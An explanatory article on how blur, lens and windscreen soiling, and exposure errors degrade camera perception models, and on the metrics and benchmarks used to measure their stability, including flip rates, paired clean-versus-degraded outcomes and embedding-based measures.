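# Testing camera perception models against blur, dirt on the lens or windscreen, and exposure errors

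## What do blur, smudges and exposure errors do to an image?

A camera perception model is a neural network that turns a camera image into labels, object boxes or some other description that a machine can act on. Driver-assistance systems use such models to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and delivery robots and traffic cameras use similar ones. These models sometimes receive poor images because a car crossing the view blurs, road dirt dries on the windscreen, or a low sun turns half the frame white. Researchers call such a change a corruption if nobody designed it to fool the model, and they call its strength on a stated scale its severity. Soiling is dirt, smudges, water or ice on the lens or on the windscreen in front of it.

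### What a perception model outputs

An image classifier assigns one class to the whole picture, such as "stop sign". An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, car, person or sky. Some newer models describe the scene in sentences.

The usual score for pixel labels is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigned to the class, divided by the number that either belong to the class or that the model assigned to it, counting each pixel once. mIoU is the average of this ratio over all classes.

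Mean intersection over union (mIoU) gives each class equal weight however few pixels it has, so it reflects errors on small things that plain accuracy can obscure. For example, if an image has 10 pixels of person and 90 of road, a model might label 8 pixels as person and get 6 of them right. For the person class, the overlap is 6 pixels and the union is 10 + 8 − 6 = 12, so the score is 0.50. For the road class, the overlap is 88 and the union is 94, so the score is 0.94. The mIoU is the average of the two, 0.72, although the model labelled 94% of the pixels correctly. The same gap appears on real street scenes. In *On the Design of Privacy-Aware Cameras*, Carvalho, Ennaffi and colleagues (2022) trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a set of images from 50 cities in and around Germany. On undegraded images, the network reached an overall accuracy of 0.939 but an mIoU of 0.649.

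### From the scene to the network

Light from the scene passes through the windscreen, if the camera sits behind one, and then through the lens, which focuses it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) divides the camera into five parts: the lens, the body, the Bayer filter (a mosaic of tiny colour filters), the image sensor and the image signal processor. The sensor measures how much light falls on each pixel during the exposure. The processor then rebuilds full colour from the mosaic, reduces noise and adjusts brightness, and the network receives only this processed image.

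Soiling acts at the start of this chain, on the outer glass. Defocus arises in the lens. Motion blur builds up on the sensor because the picture moves across it during the exposure. Exposure errors start when the aperture and exposure time let in too much or too little light, but the lasting damage to the image happens where the sensor reaches its limits.

One formula covers most of the chain. *Removing Diffraction Image Artifacts in Under-Display Camera via Dynamic Skip Connection Network* (2021) gives it for cameras that sit beneath a display, though nothing in it is peculiar to them:

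$$\hat{y} = \phi[C(x * k + n)]$$

Here $x$ is the light from the scene, $k$ is a blur kernel, $*$ is convolution (explained below) and $n$ is camera noise. The function $C$ clips values above a maximum to that maximum, and $\phi$ is a tone curve that makes the picture look natural to people.

The order of blur and clipping matters. Suppose a sensor records at most 255 units, and a distant headlamp is one pixel wide and 2,550 units bright. If the lamp moves across ten pixels during the exposure, each pixel collects a tenth of the light, or 255 units, and the result is a streak of ten fully white pixels. If software instead blurs a finished, sharp image of the same lamp, clipping has already cut the lamp to 255 units, so each of the ten pixels gets about 25 and the streak is dim. Many synthetic tests add blur to finished images in this way.

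### Blur

Blurring an image by convolution replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using a table of weights called a kernel. With a kernel that averages three pixels in a row, a sharp edge with the values 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90 becomes 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90. The edge remains but is less steep. A thin bright line with the values 0, 0, 90, 0, 0 becomes 0, 30, 30, 30, 0 and keeps only a third of its contrast. As blur increases, fine detail therefore disappears long before large shapes do.

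For motion, the kernel is a line along the direction of travel. Its length follows from simple geometry. If an object at distance $Z$ moves sideways at speed $v$ during an exposure of length $t$, and the focal length is $f$ pixels, the smear is

$$\frac{f \, v \, t}{Z}$$

pixels long. A car crossing at 10 m/s, 20 m away, moves 10 cm during a 10 ms exposure. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, that comes to 2,000 × 0.1 / 20 = 10 pixels. A car 4.5 m long spans 450 pixels at that distance, so the smear softens its two ends and leaves the overall shape alone. Lettering on its door with upright strokes 2 cm wide is another matter: the strokes are two pixels wide and keep at most a fifth of their contrast.

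The camera's own movement also blurs the image. If the vehicle turns at 30 degrees per second, the same exposure smears the background near the image centre by about 10 pixels, regardless of its distance.

For defocus, the kernel is a disc. A lens brings only one distance into perfect focus, and light from a point at any other distance spreads over a small circle on the sensor. The diameter of that circle is

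$$\frac{A \, f \, |Z - Z_0|}{Z \, (Z_0 - f)}$$

where $A$ is the diameter of the aperture, $Z_0$ is the distance in focus, and all lengths are in the same unit. Long lenses with wide apertures blur most. Carvalho and colleagues wanted strong blur, because they were designing a camera that could not read licence plates, and they simulated an 80 mm lens with an aperture of 28.6 mm, pixels of 4.4 µm and the focus at 400 m. By the formula, a point 20 m away spreads over about 25 pixels, and a point 100 m away over about 4.

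A driving camera with the focal length in the car example is far less prone to this defocus. With pixels of the same size, its focal length of 2,000 pixels is 8.8 mm. At the same ratio of focal length to aperture, and with the focus again at 400 m, the point at 20 m spreads over less than a third of a pixel. So if the scene is visibly out of focus on a lens this short, the focus has usually shifted.

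Applying a single blur kernel to the whole image is a simplification, because blur in a real photograph varies across the frame. Motion blur can smear a crossing car but leave the parked car beside it sharp, and defocus varies with depth. To account for depth, Carvalho and colleagues split each image into layers by distance, blurred each layer by its own amount and added the layers up. Errors in the depth map therefore cause errors in the blur. Where Cityscapes had no depth value, they set the depth to zero, and those patches came out with too much blur.

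### Soiling

The simplest model of a dirty lens is a mix of two pictures:

$$I = (1 - m)\,S + m\,D$$

$S$ is the clean scene, $D$ is the light that comes from the dirt, and $m$ is a mask that runs from 0 where the glass is clean to 1 where the dirt hides the scene completely. If two neighbouring patches of the scene have brightness 40 and 80, the mask value is 0.3 and the dirt has brightness 120, the patches come out at 64 and 92. Both are brighter than before, but the second is no longer twice as bright as the first.

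It might seem odd that dirt gives off light at all. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, separate its two effects. The dirt absorbs part of the light from the scene, which darkens the region, and it also scatters stray light from elsewhere into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the same region. Their model is

$$I = I_0 \cdot (\alpha * k) + I_\alpha * k$$

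where $I_0$ is the clean scene, $\alpha$ is the fraction of light that the dirt lets through at each point, $I_\alpha$ is the scattered light, and $k$ is the defocus kernel of the dirt layer. Only the dirt goes through the convolution here. The scene stays in focus.

This is why a speck on the glass shows up as a faint, wide shadow instead of a sharp spot. For example, an opaque speck 1 mm wide might sit on a windscreen 5 cm in front of the driving camera above, whose aperture is about 3.1 mm wide. In an ideal pinhole camera, the speck would appear as a black dot 40 pixels across. In the real camera, light from any distant point arrives as a bundle as wide as the aperture. The speck blocks only part of that bundle, and the rest still comes to a focus. The result is a shadow about 165 pixels across that dims the scene by at most about 10 percent.

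The shadow multiplies the scene, so edges inside it remain, but at lower contrast. Gu and colleagues point out that if $\alpha * k$ is zero, however, no light from the scene gets through and there is nothing to restore. A blob of mud 10 mm wide on the same windscreen is wider than the whole bundle of light, so it would black out a disc of roughly 270 pixels at its centre.

To measure the veil, Gu and colleagues projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographed them through a dirty lens. The black squares sent no light, so any light the camera recorded there came from the dirt. The researchers found that the veil depended on the dirt pattern and the total light falling on the lens but, unlike the shadow, not on what lay behind it. A prediction from this simplified model matched a photograph of the fully lit scene to within 0.6 percent on average.

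The same smudge can therefore be harmless under cloud and serious in sunshine. In the example with the two patches, if the surrounding light grows fourfold while the patches stay in shade, the veil grows from 36 to 144. The patches then come out at 172 and 200, which are hard to tell apart. However, the model is least reliable in this sort of light. Gu and colleagues say that their simplification fails when light comes very unevenly from different directions, as it does when the sun is low ahead.

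Water doesn't fit the mixing formula well, because a drop also bends light. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Let's See Clearly*, rendered their artificial dirt in 3D software, where each particle could refract, scatter and absorb light. Condensation blurs and veils the scene. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) attributes the light added by thick dirt to reflection off the dirt's surface, not to scattering through it.

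Test builders often use a simpler method. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a degraded copy of the nuScenes driving dataset, overlays scaled and rotated dirt patches on finished images, with a blending factor between 0.1 and 0.3 and three levels of severity. It makes the patches stronger where the image is bright. This matches the shadow, which removes a fixed fraction of the light, but not the veil as Gu and colleagues measured it.

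Even a clean camera scatters a little light. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) describes how scattering inside the optics, the body and the sensor lets one bright object lower the contrast of the entire image.

### Exposure

The light reaching each pixel is roughly proportional to the exposure time. Exposure errors cause problems through noise in the dark parts of the image and clipping in the bright parts.

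Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so the number a pixel collects varies from one shot to the next, by about $\sqrt{N}$ when the average is $N$. With an average of 10,000 photons, the variation is about 100, or 1 percent of the signal. At a hundredth of the exposure, the average is 100 photons and the variation is about 10, or 10 percent. The sensor's electronics add noise that doesn't shrink with the exposure. Brightening the dark picture in software brightens the noise along with the signal.

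Overexposure permanently removes detail wherever the light exceeds the sensor's maximum. If two parts of a white van send 300 and 400 units of light to a sensor with a maximum of 255, both pixels are recorded as 255. Later processing cannot recover which part was brighter or by how much. A network may infer from the surroundings that there was a door seam there, but only another frame with a shorter exposure can supply the missing detail, which is why some cameras merge several exposures into one image.

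The van also shows why darkening a finished image is a poor imitation of a short exposure. Halving the pixel values in the finished image turns both parts the same flat grey, about 127, whereas halving the exposure time gives 150 and 200 and keeps the seam visible. In the shadows, the darkened image looks cleaner than a real short exposure, which would be grainy. This is because darkening in software scales the noise down together with the signal.

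The tone curve distorts the comparison further, because half the pixel value typically corresponds to only about a fifth of the light. Brightening a finished image to mimic overexposure is somewhat more realistic because it clips the highlights, but it leaves the shadows noisier than a real long exposure would.

Exposure and blur are also hard to separate in practice. A camera that quadruples its exposure time at dusk lengthens the crossing car's smear from 10 pixels to 40. Doubling the aperture's diameter instead would also let in four times the light, but it would double the diameter of every defocus disc. *Multiple-Aperture Photography for High Dynamic Range and Post-Capture Refocusing* (Hasinoff and Kutulakos, 2009) treats defocus, exposure and noise as a single problem because all three change with the aperture. A test that varies only one of them produces images that a real camera would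 seldom take.

### Faulty cameras and working cameras at their limits

Different causes can produce identical pixels. Possenti and colleagues sort camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar faults into five categories by cause. Hardware faults are damage or wear in the sensor, and environmental faults come from weather, dirt or light. Calibration faults are errors in the settings that govern alignment and image formation. Software faults arise in the sensor's own code, before the perception model runs. Synergistic faults arise when several of these causes interact.

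The effects in this section fall in different parts of the scheme. The last column of the table gives the safety standard that Possenti and colleagues tentatively match to each origin.

| Effect on the image | Entry in the taxonomy | Origin | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too dark or too bright, from a failed shutter or diaphragm | Brightness | Hardware | ISO 26262 |
| Motion blur, from a failed stabiliser | Broken vibration reduction | Hardware | ISO 26262 |
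| Defocus | Blurred image | Calibration | ISO 26262 |
| Mud, dirt or insects on the glass | Window contamination | Environmental | ISO 21448 |
| Moisture film | Condensation | Environmental | ISO 21448 |
| Saturation from direct sun | Strong sunlight / flare | Environmental | ISO 21448 |
| Moisture in a cracked lens | Broken lens and condensation | Synergistic | Both |

The taxonomy lists no fault for the most ordinary kind of motion blur, which occurs when a car crosses in front of a working camera.

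The taxonomy comes with free software that adds the faults to existing recordings. It has 41 camera routines: 15 for hardware faults, 13 for environmental faults, 4 for calibration faults, 6 for software faults and 3 for synergistic faults. Faults that can vary in strength have four severities: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. A crack or deposit keeps the same pattern from frame to frame while the scene moves behind it, as real dirt does.

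The routines work on finished images, so they have the problems with blur and darkening described above. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severities against damaged or dirty cameras, so there is no measured basis for treating "severe" dirt and "severe" blur as equally severe. Their examples, one frame per sensor type, show what each fault looks like but don't measure how much it degrades a perception model's performance.

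The two standards in the table cover different hazards, and the difference matters for testing. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by malfunctions of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, where something has broken or behaves in a way its designers did not intend. The 2011 edition, as listed by ANSI, the American standards institute, expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses that gap by covering hazards from functions that work as built but still aren't good enough. It excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

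A shutter that sticks open and overexposes every frame is a malfunction, but if low sun overexposes the image from a working camera, the system has reached a performance limit. Electronic self-checks may catch the stuck shutter. They won't flag the sun or a smudge on the windscreen, because every component is working correctly and the weakness shows only in how the perception model interprets the image. Some cases are hard to classify. Possenti and colleagues note that a camera that drifts out of calibration with age could fall under either standard, depending on how the safety analysis treats it.

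## What does it mean for a model to be stable under such changes, and how is it measured?

A model's stability is the degree to which its output stays the same when the image gets worse but the scene doesn't change. For example, a model that finds a pedestrian in a clean image should still find her in a slightly blurred version of it. A camera behind a smudged windscreen passes its electronic self-checks, so testers have to look at the model's output to learn whether the smudge matters. A paired test compares the model's outputs on a clean and a degraded version of the same image.

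### The definition

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the clean image and $T_k(x)$ the degraded image, where $k$ might be the length of a smear, a pattern of dirt or a change in exposure. Let $K$ be the range of values that the tester cares about. The model is stable at $x$ over that range if

$$f(T_k(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ in } K$$

The claim that a model is "stable under motion blur" means little without the range of blur, because the same model may work under a 5-pixel smear and fail at 10. Stability is also undesirable once the image no longer contains the information the model needs. A large blob of mud can hide a whole pedestrian, and any detection of her from that one image would be a guess.

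Requiring identical outputs on the clean and degraded images suits a model that outputs a single label. It is too strict for boxes and pixel labels, because a boundary that moves by one pixel would count as a failure. A tester can instead use the output on the clean image as the reference, measure how much the output on the degraded image overlaps with it, and set a tolerance.

The definition doesn't mention the truth. A classifier that labels every image "road" is perfectly stable and useless. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore define two separate quantities. With $y$ as the true label, they are

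$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

$$\text{perturbation robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[P(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x))\big]$$

Here $c$ is a corruption, $\varepsilon$ is a small perturbation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Corruption robustness is accuracy on degraded images. Perturbation robustness is how often the model's prediction stays the same when an image changes slightly. The two measures can rank models differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that VGG networks, an older design, did worse than the newer ResNets on corrupted images but could be just as stable, or more so, under small perturbations.

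### Average and worst case

Both formulas are averages, whereas the definition of stability above is a worst-case condition, because a single bad value of $k$ breaks it. The average can therefore be much lower than the share of unstable images. Suppose a tester degrades every image in 15 ways and finds that 2% of the outputs differ from the clean ones. Then 2% of the images are unstable if the same images have changed outputs every time, but 30% are unstable if no image has a changed output more than once.

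Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, came close to a worst-case count. They gave illustrated physics questions to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They applied 15 random exposure shifts of 0.45 to 0.65 stops to each picture, where one stop doubles or halves the light, and counted a flip if any shift changed the model's answer. GPT-5.5 flipped on 9.6% of the pictures and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%, although both answered more than 90% of the original questions correctly.

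The chance that a single exposure shift changes an answer would be lower than these figures. The figures may also include variation unrelated to exposure, because a model that samples its words can answer the same question differently on two runs. Jung and colleagues could turn sampling off only in models that allowed it. Their open models ran with fixed decoding, so sampling didn't affect those results. On pictures of robots at work, simulated lens smudges flipped 15.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 27.0% of Gemma-3-12B's.

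Stability can also be measured by the loss of accuracy in the worst setting, rather than on the worst version of each image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models under 133 settings, each a type of image change at a given severity. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, Qwen3-VL-4B lost about 2 points of accuracy on average over the settings and 26.3 points in the worst one. The biggest losses came from resampling and geometric distortion. This is a milder standard than asking whether any change alters the model's answer for a given image, because the loss in each setting is averaged over images.

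The worst setting is also hard to guess by eye, so a tester who tries only the changes that look worst could miss the most damaging ones. Averaged over nine models, a mild blur that imitates frosted glass lowered performance by 8.1 points, while a strong darkening lowered it by 1.6.

Demanding stability under every possible change may be too much to ask. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, point out that training against the worst case can be overly conservative and cost ordinary performance. They propose stability under most changes instead of all of them. For one image, such a requirement could read

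$$P_k\big(f(T_k(x)) = f(x)\big) \geq 1 - \rho$$

with $\rho$ set to 0.01, for example. The difficulty is that the probability depends on how often each $k$ occurs. Low sun may fall within the neglected 1% for the average car, but not for one that drives west every evening. Nor can a few random draws establish that the remaining cases are harmless, which is why some methods search for the worst case directly.

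### Why limits on adversarial changes don't settle the matter

Much of the research on robustness concerns adversarial changes, which are small patterns computed to fool a particular model. Researchers usually limit the size of such a pattern, and a common limit is 8/255, meaning that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A model that is stable against every pattern within this limit may still fail under a slight change in exposure, which can change pixel values by more than 8.

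A change can exceed the per-pixel limit even when people barely notice it. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of an image with values from 0 to 1 makes the picture look only a little brighter, but it is a change of 25.5/255, about three times the limit. Even a three-pixel blur can exceed the limit, since at a sharp edge between values of 0 and 90 (out of 255) it changes the pixel on each side by 30.

Raising the limit to 25.5/255 would include the brightness shift, but also every other pattern within that limit, even those that change each pixel independently. Such a pattern has six million adjustable numbers in a two-megapixel colour image, while a brightness shift has one. The model would therefore have to be stable under a vast number of patterns that no lens or sensor would produce. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) makes the related argument that additive changes of limited size cannot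 capture natural variation, and proposes modelling that variation with a function $G(x, \delta)$, in which $\delta$ controls the change.

Conversely, a model may pass every blur and exposure test and still fail on an adversarial pattern too faint for anyone to see. The two kinds of stability are related, however. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial patterns made predictions substantially more stable under common perturbations, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

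### Counting changed labels

The simplest measure of stability is the label-change rate, the share of images whose predicted label differs between the clean and the degraded version. It needs no true labels, so a tester can compute it on raw driving footage.

An early version of this idea was ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They turned each photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten perturbations that include motion blur and brightness. In most sequences, each frame alters the one before it very slightly. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different labels:

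$$FP = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

where $m$ is the number of sequences, $n$ is the number of frames in each, and the bracket counts 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. Noise has no natural order in time, so for noise the comparison is with the clean first frame. Dividing a model's flip probability by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, gives its flip rate. A flip rate of 50% thus means that the model changes its label half as often as AlexNet, which is not the same as changing it on half the frames.

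Hendrycks and Dietterich found high unscaled rates of label change. When the object grew or shrank slightly from frame to frame, a ResNet-18 changed its top label in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames.

Comparing predictions on neighbouring frames measures flicker, which is how often a model's label changes, but not how long the label stays wrong. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 pairs of neighbours. If a model mislabels one frame and then recovers, its label changes twice and it scores 2/30. If it switches to the wrong label at frame 10 and never recovers, it scores 1/30, which counts as better even though the model is wrong for more than two thirds of the sequence.

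### Five things that can happen to an image

A tester needs the true label to tell whether a change does harm. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the outcome for each image into five states. The last column of the table gives made-up counts for 100 images.

| State | Clean image | Degraded image | Label | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
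| Retained correctness ($k$) | right | right | same | 75 |
| Harmful flip ($h$) | right | wrong | changed | 15 |
| Correction ($r$) | wrong | right | changed | 5 |
| Persistent error ($s$) | wrong | wrong | same | 3 |
| Changed error ($w$) | wrong | wrong | changed | 2 |

Suppose a model classifies 100 images, first clean and then degraded. It labels $k = 75$ correctly both times, $h = 15$ correctly only when clean, and $r = 5$ correctly only when degraded. Another $w = 2$ images get a different wrong label each time. Accuracy is $h + k$, or 90%, on the clean images and $r + k$, or 80%, on the degraded ones, a drop of $h - r$, or 10 points. However, the number of changed labels is $h + r + w$, or 22. Someone who saw only the drop might conclude that the degradation spoiled 10 images, when it spoiled 15 and repaired 5.

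The drop in accuracy doesn't determine the number of harmful flips. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on 100 images, there could be as few as 10 harmful flips, if the degradation corrects none of the original errors, or as many as 20, if it corrects all ten. Reporting that 22 labels changed narrows this range. Let $h$ be the number of harmful flips, $r$ the number of corrections, $w$ the number of wrong labels that change to a different wrong label, and $s$ the number of wrong labels that stay the same. Then $h = r + 10$ and $h + r + w = 22$, so $w = 12 - 2r$. The ten original errors are divided among $r$, $w$ and $s$, so $s = 10 - r - w = r - 2$. Since neither $w$ nor $s$ can be negative, there are between 2 and 6 corrections and between 12 and 16 harmful flips. To get the exact number, the tester has to compare the clean and degraded predictions for each image.

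For a driving system, the harmful flips usually matter most, since they include pedestrians and signs that the model misses because of dirt or blur. Treating corrections as cancelling them out would be a mistake, because missing a stop sign is just as dangerous even if blur helps the model recognise a different sign.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 vision-language models under 19 types of corruption. They found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while the models became less reliable on questions they had originally answered correctly. They chose their 849 questions partly because corruption had changed the answers of three smaller models, so the results show that such cases exist, but not how common they are among ordinary images.

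### Right answers that fall below a threshold

Even the five states leave out changes in confidence, which matter because many systems act on an output only if its confidence reaches a threshold, say 0.8. If a classifier gives "stop sign" a confidence of 0.92 on the clean image and 0.71 through a smudge, the label is right both times, but the system ignores the smudged sign. In the example of 100 images, if ten of the 75 retained correct answers fell below the threshold in this way, accuracy would still be 80%, but the system would have ten fewer correct answers to act on.

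Sui and colleagues measure this weakening without a threshold. For each answer, they take the distance between the model's confidence and the ideal, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the stop sign, that distance grows from 0.08 to 0.29. A rise isn't always a fault, because lower confidence is appropriate when the smudge makes the sign hard to read. A system that then slows down or asks the driver to take over behaves better than one that acts on a confident mistake.

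Which answers cross the threshold depends on how the clean and degraded outputs pair up. In a small example from Wei and colleagues, two images belong to the same class and the threshold is 0.8. On the clean images, the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the true class. On the degraded images, it assigns 0.6 and 0.2 to the true class, and where the true class gets 0.2, a wrong class gets 0.8.

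- If 0.9 became 0.6, and 0.6 became 0.2, the system has lost a right answer that it used to accept. It also now accepts a wrong answer on an image that it used to reject.
- If 0.9 became 0.2, and 0.6 stayed at 0.6, a right answer that the system accepted has turned into a wrong answer that it accepts.

In both cases, the five-state table has one retained correct answer and one harmful flip, and the accuracies are identical. Wei and colleagues also worked out how much can be inferred from various summaries. They proved that the number of images in each class that the model got right both times is enough to bound how many right answers fall below the threshold, and that the rest of the five-state table doesn't tighten those bounds. For accepted right answers that turn into accepted wrong ones, the full table narrowed the bounds in 195 of the 450 combinations of model and test condition they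 examined, but it often still didn't determine the exact number.

The remedy takes little extra work, because a paired test already produces both outputs for every image and the tester only has to keep them together. These records also help the tester choose which images to photograph again with a real camera.

### Stability inside the network

All the measures so far use the final output. Stability can also be measured on the embedding, a list of numbers with which a network summarises an image before any label is assigned. Many applications can share one embedding network, so testing the network once would be more convenient than testing every application.

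Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, propose a measure called DivergenceRadius. The network turns the clean image and all its degraded versions into embeddings, which one can picture as points on a sphere of radius 1. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all of those points:

$$R = \min \{\, r : \text{some centre } c \text{ has } \|e(T_k(x)) - c\| \leq r \text{ for every } k \text{ in } K \,\}$$

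where $e$ is the embedding network and $K$ includes the case of no change. If only two points determine the ball, and the angle between them is $\theta$, the radius is $\sin(\theta/2)$. A radius of 0.1 then corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees.

Liu and colleagues wanted their measure, DivergenceRadius, to have five properties. It should lie between 0 and 1, and it should never fall when the range of degradations grows. It should be 0 if every version has the same embedding, and 1 if the embeddings spread out so evenly that they sum to zero. Rotating all the embeddings together should not change it. A simpler measure based on the largest angle between two embeddings does not always reach 1 when the embeddings sum to zero. For example, three points spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle sum to zero, so their DivergenceRadius is 1, but the angle-based measure gives them 0.75 because it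 reaches 1 only when two points are opposite each other.

They tested four versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, and two versions of DINO v2, which Meta trained on 142 million images without text. The nine perturbations were JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus, elastic distortion, fog, frost, Gaussian noise and glass blur, each sampled at five evenly spaced strengths. Neither type of network was always more stable. When two networks of the same size and design were compared, DINO v2 had the larger average radius under defocus (0.146, against 0.108 for CLIP), but CLIP had the larger one under JPEG compression (0.084, against 0.038 for DINO v2).

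Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy to test whether the radius is related to errors. For a CLIP classifier that picks the text label closest to the image, glass blur lowered ImageNet accuracy the most, by 9.4 percentage points (from 68.4% to 59.0%). A classifier built on DINO v2 lost 3.7 points. Over the nine perturbations, the CLIP classifier's average radius and average loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.92. However, CLIP's radius was largest under defocus, which lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, less than glass blur did.

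This result supports using the radius to predict, without labels, which kinds of degradation will reduce these networks' accuracy most on average. It is weaker evidence about the effects that matter on the road, because the nine perturbations include neither motion blur nor dirt. A small radius also doesn't show that a model is accurate. When Liu and colleagues retrained CLIP solely to keep the embeddings of compressed and uncompressed images close together, the radius fell to 0.01 and accuracy to 0.16%, hardly better than guessing among 1,000 classes. When they also penalised changes to the embeddings of clean images, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%.

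### When a small movement changes the decision

A driving system needs particular decisions to stay the same under such changes, and these decisions can depend on a small part of the embedding. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) tested this on 2,000 road images with a hazard score built from CLIP. The score is the image's similarity to the best-matching hazard description, such as "a cyclist in the lane", minus its similarity to the best-matching description of a safe scene, such as "a clear lane ahead". A positive score means "hazard".

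Richards degraded each image in seven ways at five severities and recorded how far the embedding moved and how much the score changed. The table shows five of the seven. Its correlation column compares the ranking of images by embedding movement with their ranking by change in score, and a value of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

| Degradation | Correlation | Verdicts changed | Hazard to safe | Safe to hazard |
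|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |

Motion blur and occlusion changed the most verdicts, even though they often moved the embedding only modestly. This can happen because, as long as the best-matching descriptions stay the same, the change in score depends only on how far the embedding moves along the line from the safe description to the hazard description. Suppose that line has length 1 and the clean score is 0.05. Moving the embedding by 0.1 at right angles to the line leaves the score unchanged, but moving it by 0.1 along the line towards the safe description lowers the score to −0.05, and the model no longer reports the hazard.

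The size of the movement therefore limits how much the score can change but doesn't determine it. If the embedding doesn't move, the verdict can't change. Richards saw large changes in the score only where the embedding had moved noticeably. But a movement that looks harmless on average can still flip a verdict if the score was close to the threshold.

Jung and colleagues found the same pattern in a different kind of model. They compared subtle changes, including exposure shifts, that flipped the model's answer with ones that didn't. The internal activations moved about the same distance in both cases, on average 15.2 when the answer flipped and 15.6 when it didn't, but in different directions.

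In the hazard study, Richards compared the classifier's verdicts on the altered images with its verdicts on the clean ones, not with the truth, so some of the hazards lost under motion blur may have been false alarms to begin with. The classifier was also a simple score, not a system that drives a car. For both reasons, the study doesn't show that motion blur makes a car miss a fifth of all hazards. The occlusion was a mask over 5% to 60% of the image, which only roughly approximates dirt. The study does show that, at least for this score, a tester can't use the distance that an embedding moves as a substitute for checking whether the verdict changes.

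## How much do blur and exposure errors degrade current models, and why?

How much accuracy a model loses depends on its task as well as on the image. In a large 2019 test, blur lowered the scores of networks that label every pixel of a street scene by roughly 15 to 35 points of mIoU (mean intersection over union). Vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures lose far less accuracy under mild blur. The effects of exposure errors vary even more. Some settings barely reduce accuracy, but a classifier does no better than guessing when photographs are dark enough.

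### Blur in street scenes

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, trained segmentation networks on clean images and tested them on degraded ones. Most of the corruptions came from ImageNet-C, a synthetic set that Hendrycks and Dietterich made for classifiers, with five severities each. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes for five of the twelve networks, the first three of which are versions of DeepLabv3+. Blur scores are averaged over all five severities, but noise scores cover only the three mildest because noise lowered the scores so much.

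| Network | Clean | Motion blur | Defocus | Gaussian noise | Camera-like noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 6.5 | 30.9 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 6.4 | 26.9 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 5.5 | 29.7 |
| FCN8s-VGG16 | 66.7 | 42.7 | 31.1 | 6.7 | 18.8 |

Defocus degraded all twelve networks more than motion blur did, by between half a point and nearly 12 points. Nobody had matched the severities of the two effects, so this doesn't show that defocus is more dangerous on the road.

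Kamann and Rother also used optical design software to simulate the blur of a real lens, which is weak in the middle of the image and grows towards the edges. It lowered the scores of most networks by only about 2 points. Ordinary lens imperfections are therefore a much smaller problem than loss of focus.

Accuracy fell most for distant objects. Under blur, the networks missed people far from the camera or confused them with similar classes. In one blurred street scene, the best DeepLabv3+ network labelled riders as pedestrians and large areas of road as sidewalk, although it had labelled most of the people correctly in the clean version.

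### Why noise did more damage than blur

Gaussian noise reduced every network in the table to an mIoU below 15. Kamann and Rother relate this to a finding by Geirhos and colleagues that networks trained on ImageNet, unlike people, rely more on local texture than on an object's overall shape. Noise, snow and JPEG compression corrupt texture heavily, whereas blur and brightness changes preserve it up to a point.

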